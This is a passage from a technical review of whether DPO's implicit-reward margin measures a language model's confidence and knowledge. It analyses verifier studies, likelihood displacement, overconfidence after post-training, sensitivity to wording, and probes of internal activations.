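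Code was harder still. For four of five generators, choosing among sampled programs with the code verifier, Code-Rev, scored 1.9 to 6.8 points lower than taking the generator's single most likely program. The verifier may still have chosen better than chance, because sampled programs are often worse than the most likely one. Adding a written explanation to each program, in both training and testing, turned the losses into gains of 0.5 to 3.1 points. The explanation gives the verifier more text in which an error can show up, which would help a score based on the text's probability.

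### Scoring each step by its log-ratio

The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a program can also compute it for part of a solution. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, use this to score each step of a mathematical solution without any labels for the steps. They define the running total after $t$ tokens as

$$q_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})},$$

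and the reward of a step as the change in $q$ from its start to its end. They prove that the running total is also a kind of average of the final reward $r(x,y)$ over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the solution:

$$q_t=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le t})}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right].$$

The proof starts by dividing the final reward by β and taking the exponential, which gives the ratio of the policy's probability for the whole solution to the reference model's. This ratio is the product of the ratio for the part already written and the ratio for the rest. Averaging the second factor over the reference model's continuations cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and leaves the sum of the policy's probabilities over all continuations, which is 1.

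For example, suppose β is 1, the running total is 0, and the reference model has two equally likely continuations. If the policy gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the final rewards are ln 1.5 = 0.41 and ln 0.5 = −0.69. The average of their exponentials is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, whose log is 0, as the formula requires. The ordinary average of the rewards is lower, at −0.14, because the formula gives more weight to the continuation with the higher reward.

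Like the log-odds identity, this holds for any two language models, regardless of how well they are trained. The running total predicts the implicit reward of the finished solution, but only experiments can show whether that reward correlates with correctness.

Yuan, Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on correct and incorrect solutions to about 33,000 problems. They scored each solution by its lowest step reward and used the scores to choose among 64 solutions to each MATH500 problem. They also tested the policy and the reference model separately, which makes this the most informative comparison of the three scores:

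| Score used to choose | Solutions by Mistral 7B | Solutions by Llama 3.1 8B | Solutions by Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one sampled solution) | 9.6% | 44.6% | 63.2% |
| Reference model alone | 18.4% | 52.2% | 71.0% |
| Policy alone | 27.8% | 57.6% | 73.2% |
| Log-ratio of policy to reference | 28.8% | 57.0% | 72.2% |

The policy and the log-ratio performed equally well, since a one-point difference is only five problems. Without any training on correctness, the reference model already provided most of the improvement for the 70B model's solutions, but less than half for Mistral's. The log-ratio also did better than the researchers' version of an established method that trains on automatically generated step labels. That version scored 26.8%, 52.8% and 68.8%.

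Models that verified answers well often solved problems poorly. The DPO policy in this experiment solved 25.8% of MATH500 problems, down from 45.2% before training. Hosseini and colleagues saw the same decline after a few training steps, and Liang and colleagues' verifiers could no longer write coherent sentences. This fits the theorem by Razin and colleagues that a policy can rank correct answers perfectly even if it almost never generates one.

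One variant in this study comes closer to measuring confidence in a single answer. It trains on individual solutions rather than pairs, pushing the sigmoid of each solution's implicit reward towards 1 if the solution is correct and towards 0 if it is not. The sigmoid then estimates the probability that a solution is correct without comparing it with another. Averaged over the three generators and three numbers of candidates, the variant's best-of-N accuracy was 48.4%, compared with 50.4% for DPO. Best-of-N accuracy does not measure calibration, so it remains unclear whether solutions given a probability of 0.8 were correct 80% of the time.

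### When subtracting the reference model helps

Removing the reference model lowered accuracy in *RM-Bench*, raised it in *Generative Verifiers* and made no clear difference to the step rewards. These results may differ because, by the log-odds identity, the margin keeps only the change made by training. Subtracting the reference model's log-odds therefore helps if they are mostly noise and hurts if they contain useful information about which answer is correct.

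Suppose training shifts the log-odds towards the correct answer by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 4 across pairs. The reference model also favours the correct answer by 2 on average, and the two quantities are independent and normally distributed. Accuracy then depends on how much the reference model's log-odds vary:

| Standard deviation of the reference model's log-odds | Reference model alone | Policy alone | Margin |
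|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (answers of similar length and style) | 69% | 76% | 69% |
| 40 (answers of very different length) | 52% | 54% | 69% |

In the first row, the policy combines two equally good sources of information, while the margin uses only one. In the second row, differences in length dominate every measure except the margin.

The verifier studies resemble the first row, because all the candidates are attempts at the same problem by the same generator, and the reference model has some mathematical skill of its own. The reasoning section of RewardBench, where accuracy rose slightly without the reference model, also fits the first row. *RM-Bench* resembles the second row, because six of its nine comparisons mix lengths by design.

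Yuan, Li and colleagues give a similar explanation for their own results. A good step may already be likely under the reference model, which lowers its log-ratio, while a bad step that is unlikely under both models is penalised only slightly. They argue that this is useful in training, where it prevents further pressure on steps the model already gets right, but undesirable when choosing between finished answers.

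The training labels also matter. The verifiers learned from solutions checked for correctness, so the change from training carries information about correctness. The policies in *RM-Bench* learned from general preferences, which may carry very little information about whether a calculation is right. If so, the policy alone should do at least as well as the margin on the benchmark's same-style mathematics pairs. Reporting results for those pairs separately would test this.

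Anyone with a few hundred verified pairs can fit a logistic regression with one weight for the policy's log-odds and another for the reference model's, instead of choosing between DPO's implicit reward and the policy alone. DPO's formula fixes the weights at β and −β, and using the policy alone sets the second weight to zero. The best weights may lie between these two settings.

### Output probabilities after DPO

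The most direct measurements of calibration against correct answers test output probabilities, not margins. *Know When You're Wrong* compares three ways of training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same seven tasks. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) imitates correct answers, GRPO rewards them through reinforcement learning, and DPO contrasts them with rejected ones.

For multiple-choice and other classification tasks, the confidence is the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all the allowed labels. For open-ended questions, the model sees its own answer and the question "Is this answer correct?", and the confidence is the probability of "Yes" divided by the total for "Yes" and "No". The table gives averages over the seven tasks:

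| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The paper concludes that DPO makes confidence less reliable. This is clearly true compared with SFT, but the results are mixed compared with the starting model, because ECE fell. The paper attributes the drop to higher accuracy, which brings accuracy closer to the model's confidence, almost always near 1. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the DPO model's least confident tenth of answers had an average confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 58%. The average confidence in every other tenth rounded to 1.000.

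The drop in AUROC comes almost entirely from GSM8K, where it fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The average across the other six tasks was 0.81 both before and after DPO. GSM8K and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, were the only two training datasets in which the rejected answer was an empty string. Such pairs teach a policy to write something instead of nothing, and contain no information about how correct solutions differ from incorrect ones. They may not have caused the drop, however, because AUROC rose on TriviaQA, and because confidence on both datasets came from the "Yes" or "No" question, for which the training data included separate pairs with right and wrong verdicts.

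Those verdicts also help explain why SFT succeeded. The training data paired correct and incorrect solutions with the right reply to "Is this answer correct?", so SFT trained the model on the judgement that the test measures. Fine-tuning only on good answers might not improve calibration as much.

These results are weak evidence about margin confidence, because output probabilities are on a very different scale. The experiment used a β of 0.05. Suppose the starting model is evenly split between two labels and DPO training produces a margin of 1. The margin confidence is 0.73, but by the log-odds identity the policy's log-odds have risen by 1/0.05 = 20, so the output probability of the favoured label is about 0.999999998. A policy's margins could therefore be perfectly calibrated while its output probabilities were badly overconfident. Computing the margins for the classification tasks would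 additionally require only the log-probabilities of the same labels under the starting model.

### Adding a calibration term to DPO

Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, try to prevent this overconfidence during preference training. They add a second term to DPO's loss for every token. If $c$ is the probability of the model's most likely token and $z$ is the chance that this token is the right one, the term is

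$$z(1-c)+(1-z)c,$$

which is the average distance between the confidence and the outcome. Since the true $z$ is unknown, they replace it with the sigmoid of the difference between the probability of the token in the training answer and that of its strongest competitor. For rejected answers they use one minus this value.

Parikh and colleagues show that the average distance is never smaller than the calibration error, so driving it to zero would also remove the error. But the average distance is not lowest when the confidence is calibrated. For a token that is right 70% of the time, it is 0.42 at a confidence of 0.7 and only 0.30 at a confidence of 1. Minimising it therefore pushes confidence towards 1 whenever the token is more likely right than wrong. Because the formula does not guarantee better calibration, any improvement has to be shown by experiment.

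Compared with ordinary DPO, adding the extra term lowered ECE by 2.2 to 7.6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions similar to the training data and by 1.5 to 10.4 points on other datasets, with little or no loss of accuracy. The gains over the strongest competing fix were smaller, at 0.2 to 1.2 points on similar data and 1.2 to 5.1 points on other data. Considerable miscalibration can remain. In one comparison with the same random seed, ECE was 0.181 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.195 after DPO and 0.176 after DPO with the extra term. These figures describe the probabilities of predicted answers. The extra term also changes the policy's log-ratios, and therefore its margins, but the figures do not show whether margin confidence becomes better or worse calibrated.

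## What the confidence does and does not show about the model's knowledge

To conclude from a margin confidence of 0.95 that the model knows the first answer is right, one must assume that the margin reflects what labellers would prefer, that labellers prefer right answers, and that the policy responds to the facts rather than to features such as tone or wording. "Knowledge" here can mean only that the model contains information that separates the right answer from wrong ones, that this information still does so when the wording changes, and that the model uses it when it answers.

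### When labels follow correctness

The case for the conclusion is strongest when a program has checked the training answers. Suppose exactly one answer in each pair is right, and the label matches the right answer with probability $a$. Let $c$ be the chance that answer 1 is the right one, given everything the policy can detect. The share of labels that favour answer 1 is then

$$p=ac+(1-a)(1-c).$$

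DPO's loss is lowest when the margin confidence equals $p$, so one can recover the chance of being right from the confidence:

$$c=\frac{p-(1-a)}{2a-1}.$$

With perfect labels, the confidence equals the probability that answer 1 is right. If that probability is 80%, the confidence is 0.74 when labels are right 90% of the time and 0.56 when they are right 60% of the time. This calculation assumes that labelling errors are equally common on every question. Where labellers share a misconception, the proportion of correct labels, $a$, falls below 0.5, and a higher confidence means that the answer is less likely to be right.

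Results from the verifier that Yuan, Li and colleagues trained on checked solutions support this best case. The verifier's log-ratio was informative about correctness, but no more so than its output probability alone.

### A fact the model already knew

Suppose the reference model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the right answer to a question and 0.02 to a wrong one. After preference training, the policy assigns them 0.96 and 0.019. The log-ratios are 0.010 and −0.051, so with a β of 0.1 the margin is 0.006 and the confidence is 0.50. The normalised output probability, which is the right answer's share of the two probabilities, is 0.96/(0.96 + 0.019) = 0.98.

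The margin is close to zero because it measures what training changed, and training had almost nothing to change. A half-learned fact can score higher:

| | Reference model: right / wrong | Policy: right / wrong | Margin confidence in the right answer | Normalised output probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known before training | 0.95 / 0.02 | 0.96 / 0.019 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Half-learned during training | 0.001 / 0.95 | 0.40 / 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

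In the second row, the policy is still more likely to give the wrong answer.

A margin confidence near 0.5 is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the answer. DPO's derivation seems to contradict this, because if 99% of labellers would prefer the right answer, the optimal policy has a margin of 4.6 whatever the reference model knew. But by the log-odds identity, that margin requires the odds in the first row to rise from about 48 to 1 to about 4 × 10²¹ to 1. Training pushes in that direction on the pairs it contains, but for a question outside the training data, the change has to come from generalisation and may be tiny.

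### Two false answers and two falling probabilities

In the toy example about Australia's capital, the margin confidence in Sydney over Melbourne is 0.73, although both answers are false. Comparing more candidates helps only if they include the right answer.

Nor does a large margin mean that training made the preferred answer more likely, since DPO can widen the gap while lowering both answers' probabilities. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked this in GPT-2 Medium, which it trained on 100 pairs of dialogues for far longer than usual:

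| Pass through the data | Chosen answers: mean log-probability | Rejected answers: mean log-probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The log-probability gap between chosen and rejected answers grew by 117. With a β of 0.1, this adds 11.7 to the average margin, enough for a confidence of 0.99999. Over the same period, the typical chosen answer became about 3 × 10²⁶ times less likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also found that chosen answers became less likely on test data.

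Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and reproduced it by training models on a single prompt that asked whether they agreed with a statement, using one-token answers. When OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten runs, while "Yes" often became much more likely. If the probability of "Never" had meanwhile fallen from 0.05 to 10⁻⁸, the margin confidence in "No" would be 0.75 with a β of 0.1, even though the model would answer "No" only about 1% of the time.

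Displacement arises partly from the model's last layer, which holds a vector for each token. When "No" is preferred to "Never", a training step moves the model's internal state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Anything the two vectors share, such as negation, cancels in the subtraction, and the remaining direction may fit "Yes" better than "No". Similar answers are therefore the most prone to displacement, and preference datasets contain many of them. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) gives an example of two good answers with quality scores of 0.95 and 0.91 out of 1, which DPO treats only as a winner and a loser.

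Displacement can reverse the intended effect of training. When Razin, Malladi and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Filtering out the pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations prevented this more effectively than adding a loss term that trains the policy to write the chosen answers. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found, however, that such a term largely stops the chosen answers' probability from falling.

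Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show why DPO's KL penalty doesn't prevent displacement. The penalty in the original RLHF objective covers every possible answer, but the same DPO loss also follows from a penalty that covers only the answers in the dataset. For each of those answers, the penalty is proportional to $t\log t$, where $t$ is the policy's probability divided by the reference model's, and it is lowest at $t=1/e$ (about 0.37) rather than at $t=1$. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as every answer in it, the best policy under this narrower penalty gives each answer in the dataset at most 37% of its probability under the reference model.

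In one experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained for four passes over pairs of Reddit summaries. Of the chosen answers whose probability fell in the first pass, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three. The trained model's win rate against the reference model dropped from 51.8% after one pass to 34.7% after four. With a variant of DPO whose penalty is lowest at $t=1$, the win rate stayed near 51%, and only 4.21% of the answers whose probability fell in the first pass kept falling in every later pass.

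### A reward for sounding sure

Labellers may also reward an answer for its confident tone. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models have learned this preference. They made two copies of each answer taken from RewardBench and added a final line with a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one and a low score (0 to 3) to the other. They then compared the copies using an explicit reward model based on Llama 3 8B and the implicit reward of Tülu 2 7B DPO.

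Both models consistently favoured the copy of an answer with the high score, whether RewardBench labels that answer as chosen or rejected. When the chosen answer had a low score and the rejected answer a high one, both models preferred the rejected answer much more often than they did in the original pairs.

This test is particularly clean for the DPO model because the two copies are identical up to the score, so every earlier token cancels in the margin. The margin therefore measures only how much more likely preference training made a high number than a low one at the end of that answer. A calibrated model should become more likely to write a high number after a right answer and less likely after a wrong one, but training made high numbers more likely after both. Consistent with this, the DPO model's stated confidences on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, clustered near the top of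 the scale, while those of the same model before DPO were more varied.

Leng and colleagues also propose a correction that adds two terms to the DPO loss:

$$-w\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(y_c,h)-r(y_c,l)\big)+\log\sigma\big(r(y_r,l)-r(y_r,h)\big)\Big].$$

Here $r$ is the implicit reward, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected answers, $h$ and $l$ are high and low confidence scores, and $w$ sets the weight of the correction. The terms reward high scores on chosen answers and low scores on rejected ones. Compared with ordinary DPO, this lowered the ECE of stated confidence without reducing accuracy. However, the correction ties stated confidence to whether labellers chose the answer, so it helps with factual errors only where the labels reflect them.

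### Post-training and confident errors

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, argue that post-training itself makes models confidently wrong. They compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the model's answer, and counted an error as confident if this was at least 0.95. The base models made 38 to 104 confident errors each, and the tuned versions made 560 to 2,061, which is 10 to 35 times as many.

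The direction of this result is credible, but the exact multiples are not reliable because the paper's tables are inconsistent. For Qwen3 8B, errors rise from 50 to 1,768 in one table, a factor of 35, and from 92 to 924 in another, a factor of 10. For Mistral 7B, overall accuracy falls from 52.3% to 41.6% with tuning in the main table, but the breakdown by dataset implies a rise from about 36% to 48%.

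The paper's figures don't support its further claim that most of the increase comes from changes in the models' weights rather than from the chat format of the prompts. When Huang, Li and colleagues repeated the test on three tuned models without the chat format, the confident errors that remained accounted for about 51% of the increase for Mistral 7B, 34% for Qwen3 8B and 15% for Llama 3 8B. This comparison is imperfect, because the base models' prompts included two worked examples that the tuned models' plain prompts did not.

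More useful evidence comes from Tülu 3 8B, whose developers released a checkpoint from every stage of training. Its answers stayed at about three tokens throughout, so length cannot explain the changes. The last column is calculated from the two before it:

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
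| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

Confident errors more than doubled with DPO, but confident right answers also rose by more than half. DPO seems to have raised confidence fairly broadly and, to a lesser extent, made high confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had the same two effects, so DPO is not the only cause.

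The paper's explanation is that DPO's loss always rewards a larger margin. That is true of the training pairs, but it does not by itself show that confidence must rise on unrelated questions. An experiment by Huang, Li and colleagues is better evidence. They trained Mistral 7B for ten passes and removed the incentive to widen a margin beyond a limit, which was lower on prompts where the reference model was uncertain. The limit made little difference after one pass, when the model made 1,591 confident errors, against 1,630 with ordinary DPO. After eight passes, it made 1,559, against 2,409 with ordinary DPO. Limiting margins therefore reduces overconfidence under prolonged training, though the ECE of the model with the limit was still 0.332.

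All of these confidences are output probabilities, and margin confidence could be much lower on the same errors. If DPO moves a model from an even split between two answers to 0.95 for the wrong one, margin confidence with a β of 0.1 is only 0.57, though it still favours the wrong answer.

### Wording and proposition

A margin compares two strings of tokens, not two propositions, so each wording of the same answer has its own log-ratio. Suppose the policy learns to answer in full sentences:

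| Wording | Reference model | Policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Either | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The model is exactly as likely as before to name Canberra, but one wording of the answer has lost implicit reward and the other has gained it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call displacement benign when probability moves to equally good answers. Such displacement is harmless for users, but it still distorts the margin of any single wording.

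The format of an answer affects the margin in the same way. A multiple-choice answer can be a letter, a name or a sentence, and the margin for each depends on how training changed the probability of that form. For full-length answers, *RM-Bench* and the paraphrase tests by Razin, Lin and colleagues show that style and wording strongly affect the implicit reward.

Comparing two paraphrases of the same answer is a simple way to check whether the confidence is about the proposition or its wording. If it is about the proposition, it should be 0.5, and any other value comes from the wording. *reWordBench* (2025) could support a broader check, since it transforms RewardBench's inputs in 28 ways, including paraphrases that preserve meaning and style.

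Averaging confidence over several wordings may give a better estimate. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tried this with output probabilities on 7,731 facts. For each fact, they put the right answer and several wrong ones into the same sentence, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". They converted the sentences' log-probabilities into a confidence for each of five differently worded templates. Their best estimate averages the confidence in the selected answer over the five templates, counting a template as zero if it favours another answer.

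Averaging across templates lowered the calibration error (ECE with equal numbers of cases per bin) from 0.086 to 0.048 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.114 to 0.034 for Qwen3.5 9B and from 0.267 to 0.053 for Gemma 3 4B. Most of the models were overconfident, so any method that lowers their scores would have achieved part of this gain. Still, there is less reason to think a model knows a fact if its answer changes with the wording, and a single template cannot reveal such changes.

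The same design would work for margins. With five wordings of each of the two answers, a program can compute 25 margins from ten log-probabilities under the policy and ten under the reference model. If three wordings give margins of 1.2, 0.1 and −0.7, the confidences are 0.77, 0.52 and 0.33. Their average is 0.54, but their spread is more informative because it shows that the preference depends on wording. A useful test would compare the averaged margin with single margins on questions with known answers, and report AUROC and ECE for both.

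### Information inside the model

A model's internal activations may contain information that its probabilities don't reflect. Researchers look for this information by training a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations. *Inside-Out* (2025) measures knowledge by how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. In all 12 combinations of three models and four types of fact, a probe did better than any score based on the model's output. The average gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best of the output-based scores. The implicit reward also ranks answers, so researchers could add it to this comparison.

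Probes can also be used to extract a model's comparisons between texts. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, gave a model two texts and a sentence stating which was better, once ending in "1" and once in "2". They subtracted the activations at the second ending from those at the first and fitted a classifier to the difference. The classifier's output, like margin confidence, is the sigmoid of a difference, but it is computed from internal representations instead of the probabilities of the answers' words. These probes agreed with human judgements better than prompting did in nearly every test. But many tests concerned qualities such as coherence, so the probes also partly measure what people prefer.

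Probe results need careful controls. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, first reported that a small network reading a model's activations picked the reply people preferred 95.2% of the time and that a linear probe did so 84.5% of the time. In the network's test, the preferred reply always came first, and the network had learned to favour the first reply. The linear probe's test data overlapped with the training pairs. After Kirin corrected these errors, the accuracies fell to 64.7% for the network and 61.5% for the linear probe. Margin confidence avoids the ordering problem because swapping the answers only reverses the margin's sign, but it is equally vulnerable to overlap between training and test data.

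Probes do not always find hidden knowledge. In *The Alignment Paradox*, linear probes found no sign that models internally retained the right answer when they made confident errors.

### Whether the model uses the signal

Even a successful probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence affects a model's decision to abstain. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured the probability of its chosen option, rescaled with a fitted temperature. Then they repeated the questions with an option to abstain. The confidence from the first round predicted abstention in the second, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or any other predictor they tried. The model's stated confidence also helped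 predict abstention, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

They then averaged Gemma 3 27B's activations on 25 questions where it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining and on 25 where it did so only weakly, and took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to the activations on new questions, or subtracting it, changed the abstention rate from 66.5% at the low-confidence extreme to 7.0% at the high-confidence extreme.

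This is strong evidence that a direction in the activations controls abstention, but weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence in the facts, because the researchers built it partly from the model's probability of abstaining. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers. But Gemma always gave its most probable option, so that shift is almost the same as the decision it is supposed to explain. The result from the first two rounds avoids this problem, because the model had no option to abstain when the researchers measured its confidence.

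Margin confidence has an added difficulty because the policy doesn't have access to the reference model's probabilities when it answers, so it cannot use the margin itself. At most, the margin could correlate with some internal signal that the policy does use.

The studies covered here subject margin confidence to only some of these tests:

| Test | Other measures | Margin confidence |
|---|---|---|
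| Ranking checked right answers above wrong ones | Output probability and P(True) pass | Passes after training on checked solutions, but one policy trained on general preferences was close to guessing on mathematics and code |
| Giving the same verdict in new words | Averaging over wordings improves the calibration of output probabilities | Fails: in one experiment, accuracy on mathematics fell to near chance on solutions with different wording |
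| Ignoring an attached confidence score | Explicit reward models also fail | Fails |
| Matching the frequency of right answers | GPT-4o's rescaled output probability had an ECE of 0.046 | No result |
| Ranking answers as well as an internal probe | P(True) comes closest but falls short | No result |
| Predicting when the model abstains | Output probability and stated confidence pass | No result |

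Researchers could fill in the last three rows using Tülu 3's public checkpoints. With the checkpoints from before and after DPO, they could use the training reward formula to compute the margin between the model's answer to each PopQA question and its most likely alternative, in several wordings. They could then check whether the margin, the output probability or a probe best predicts errors and abstentions on the same questions.
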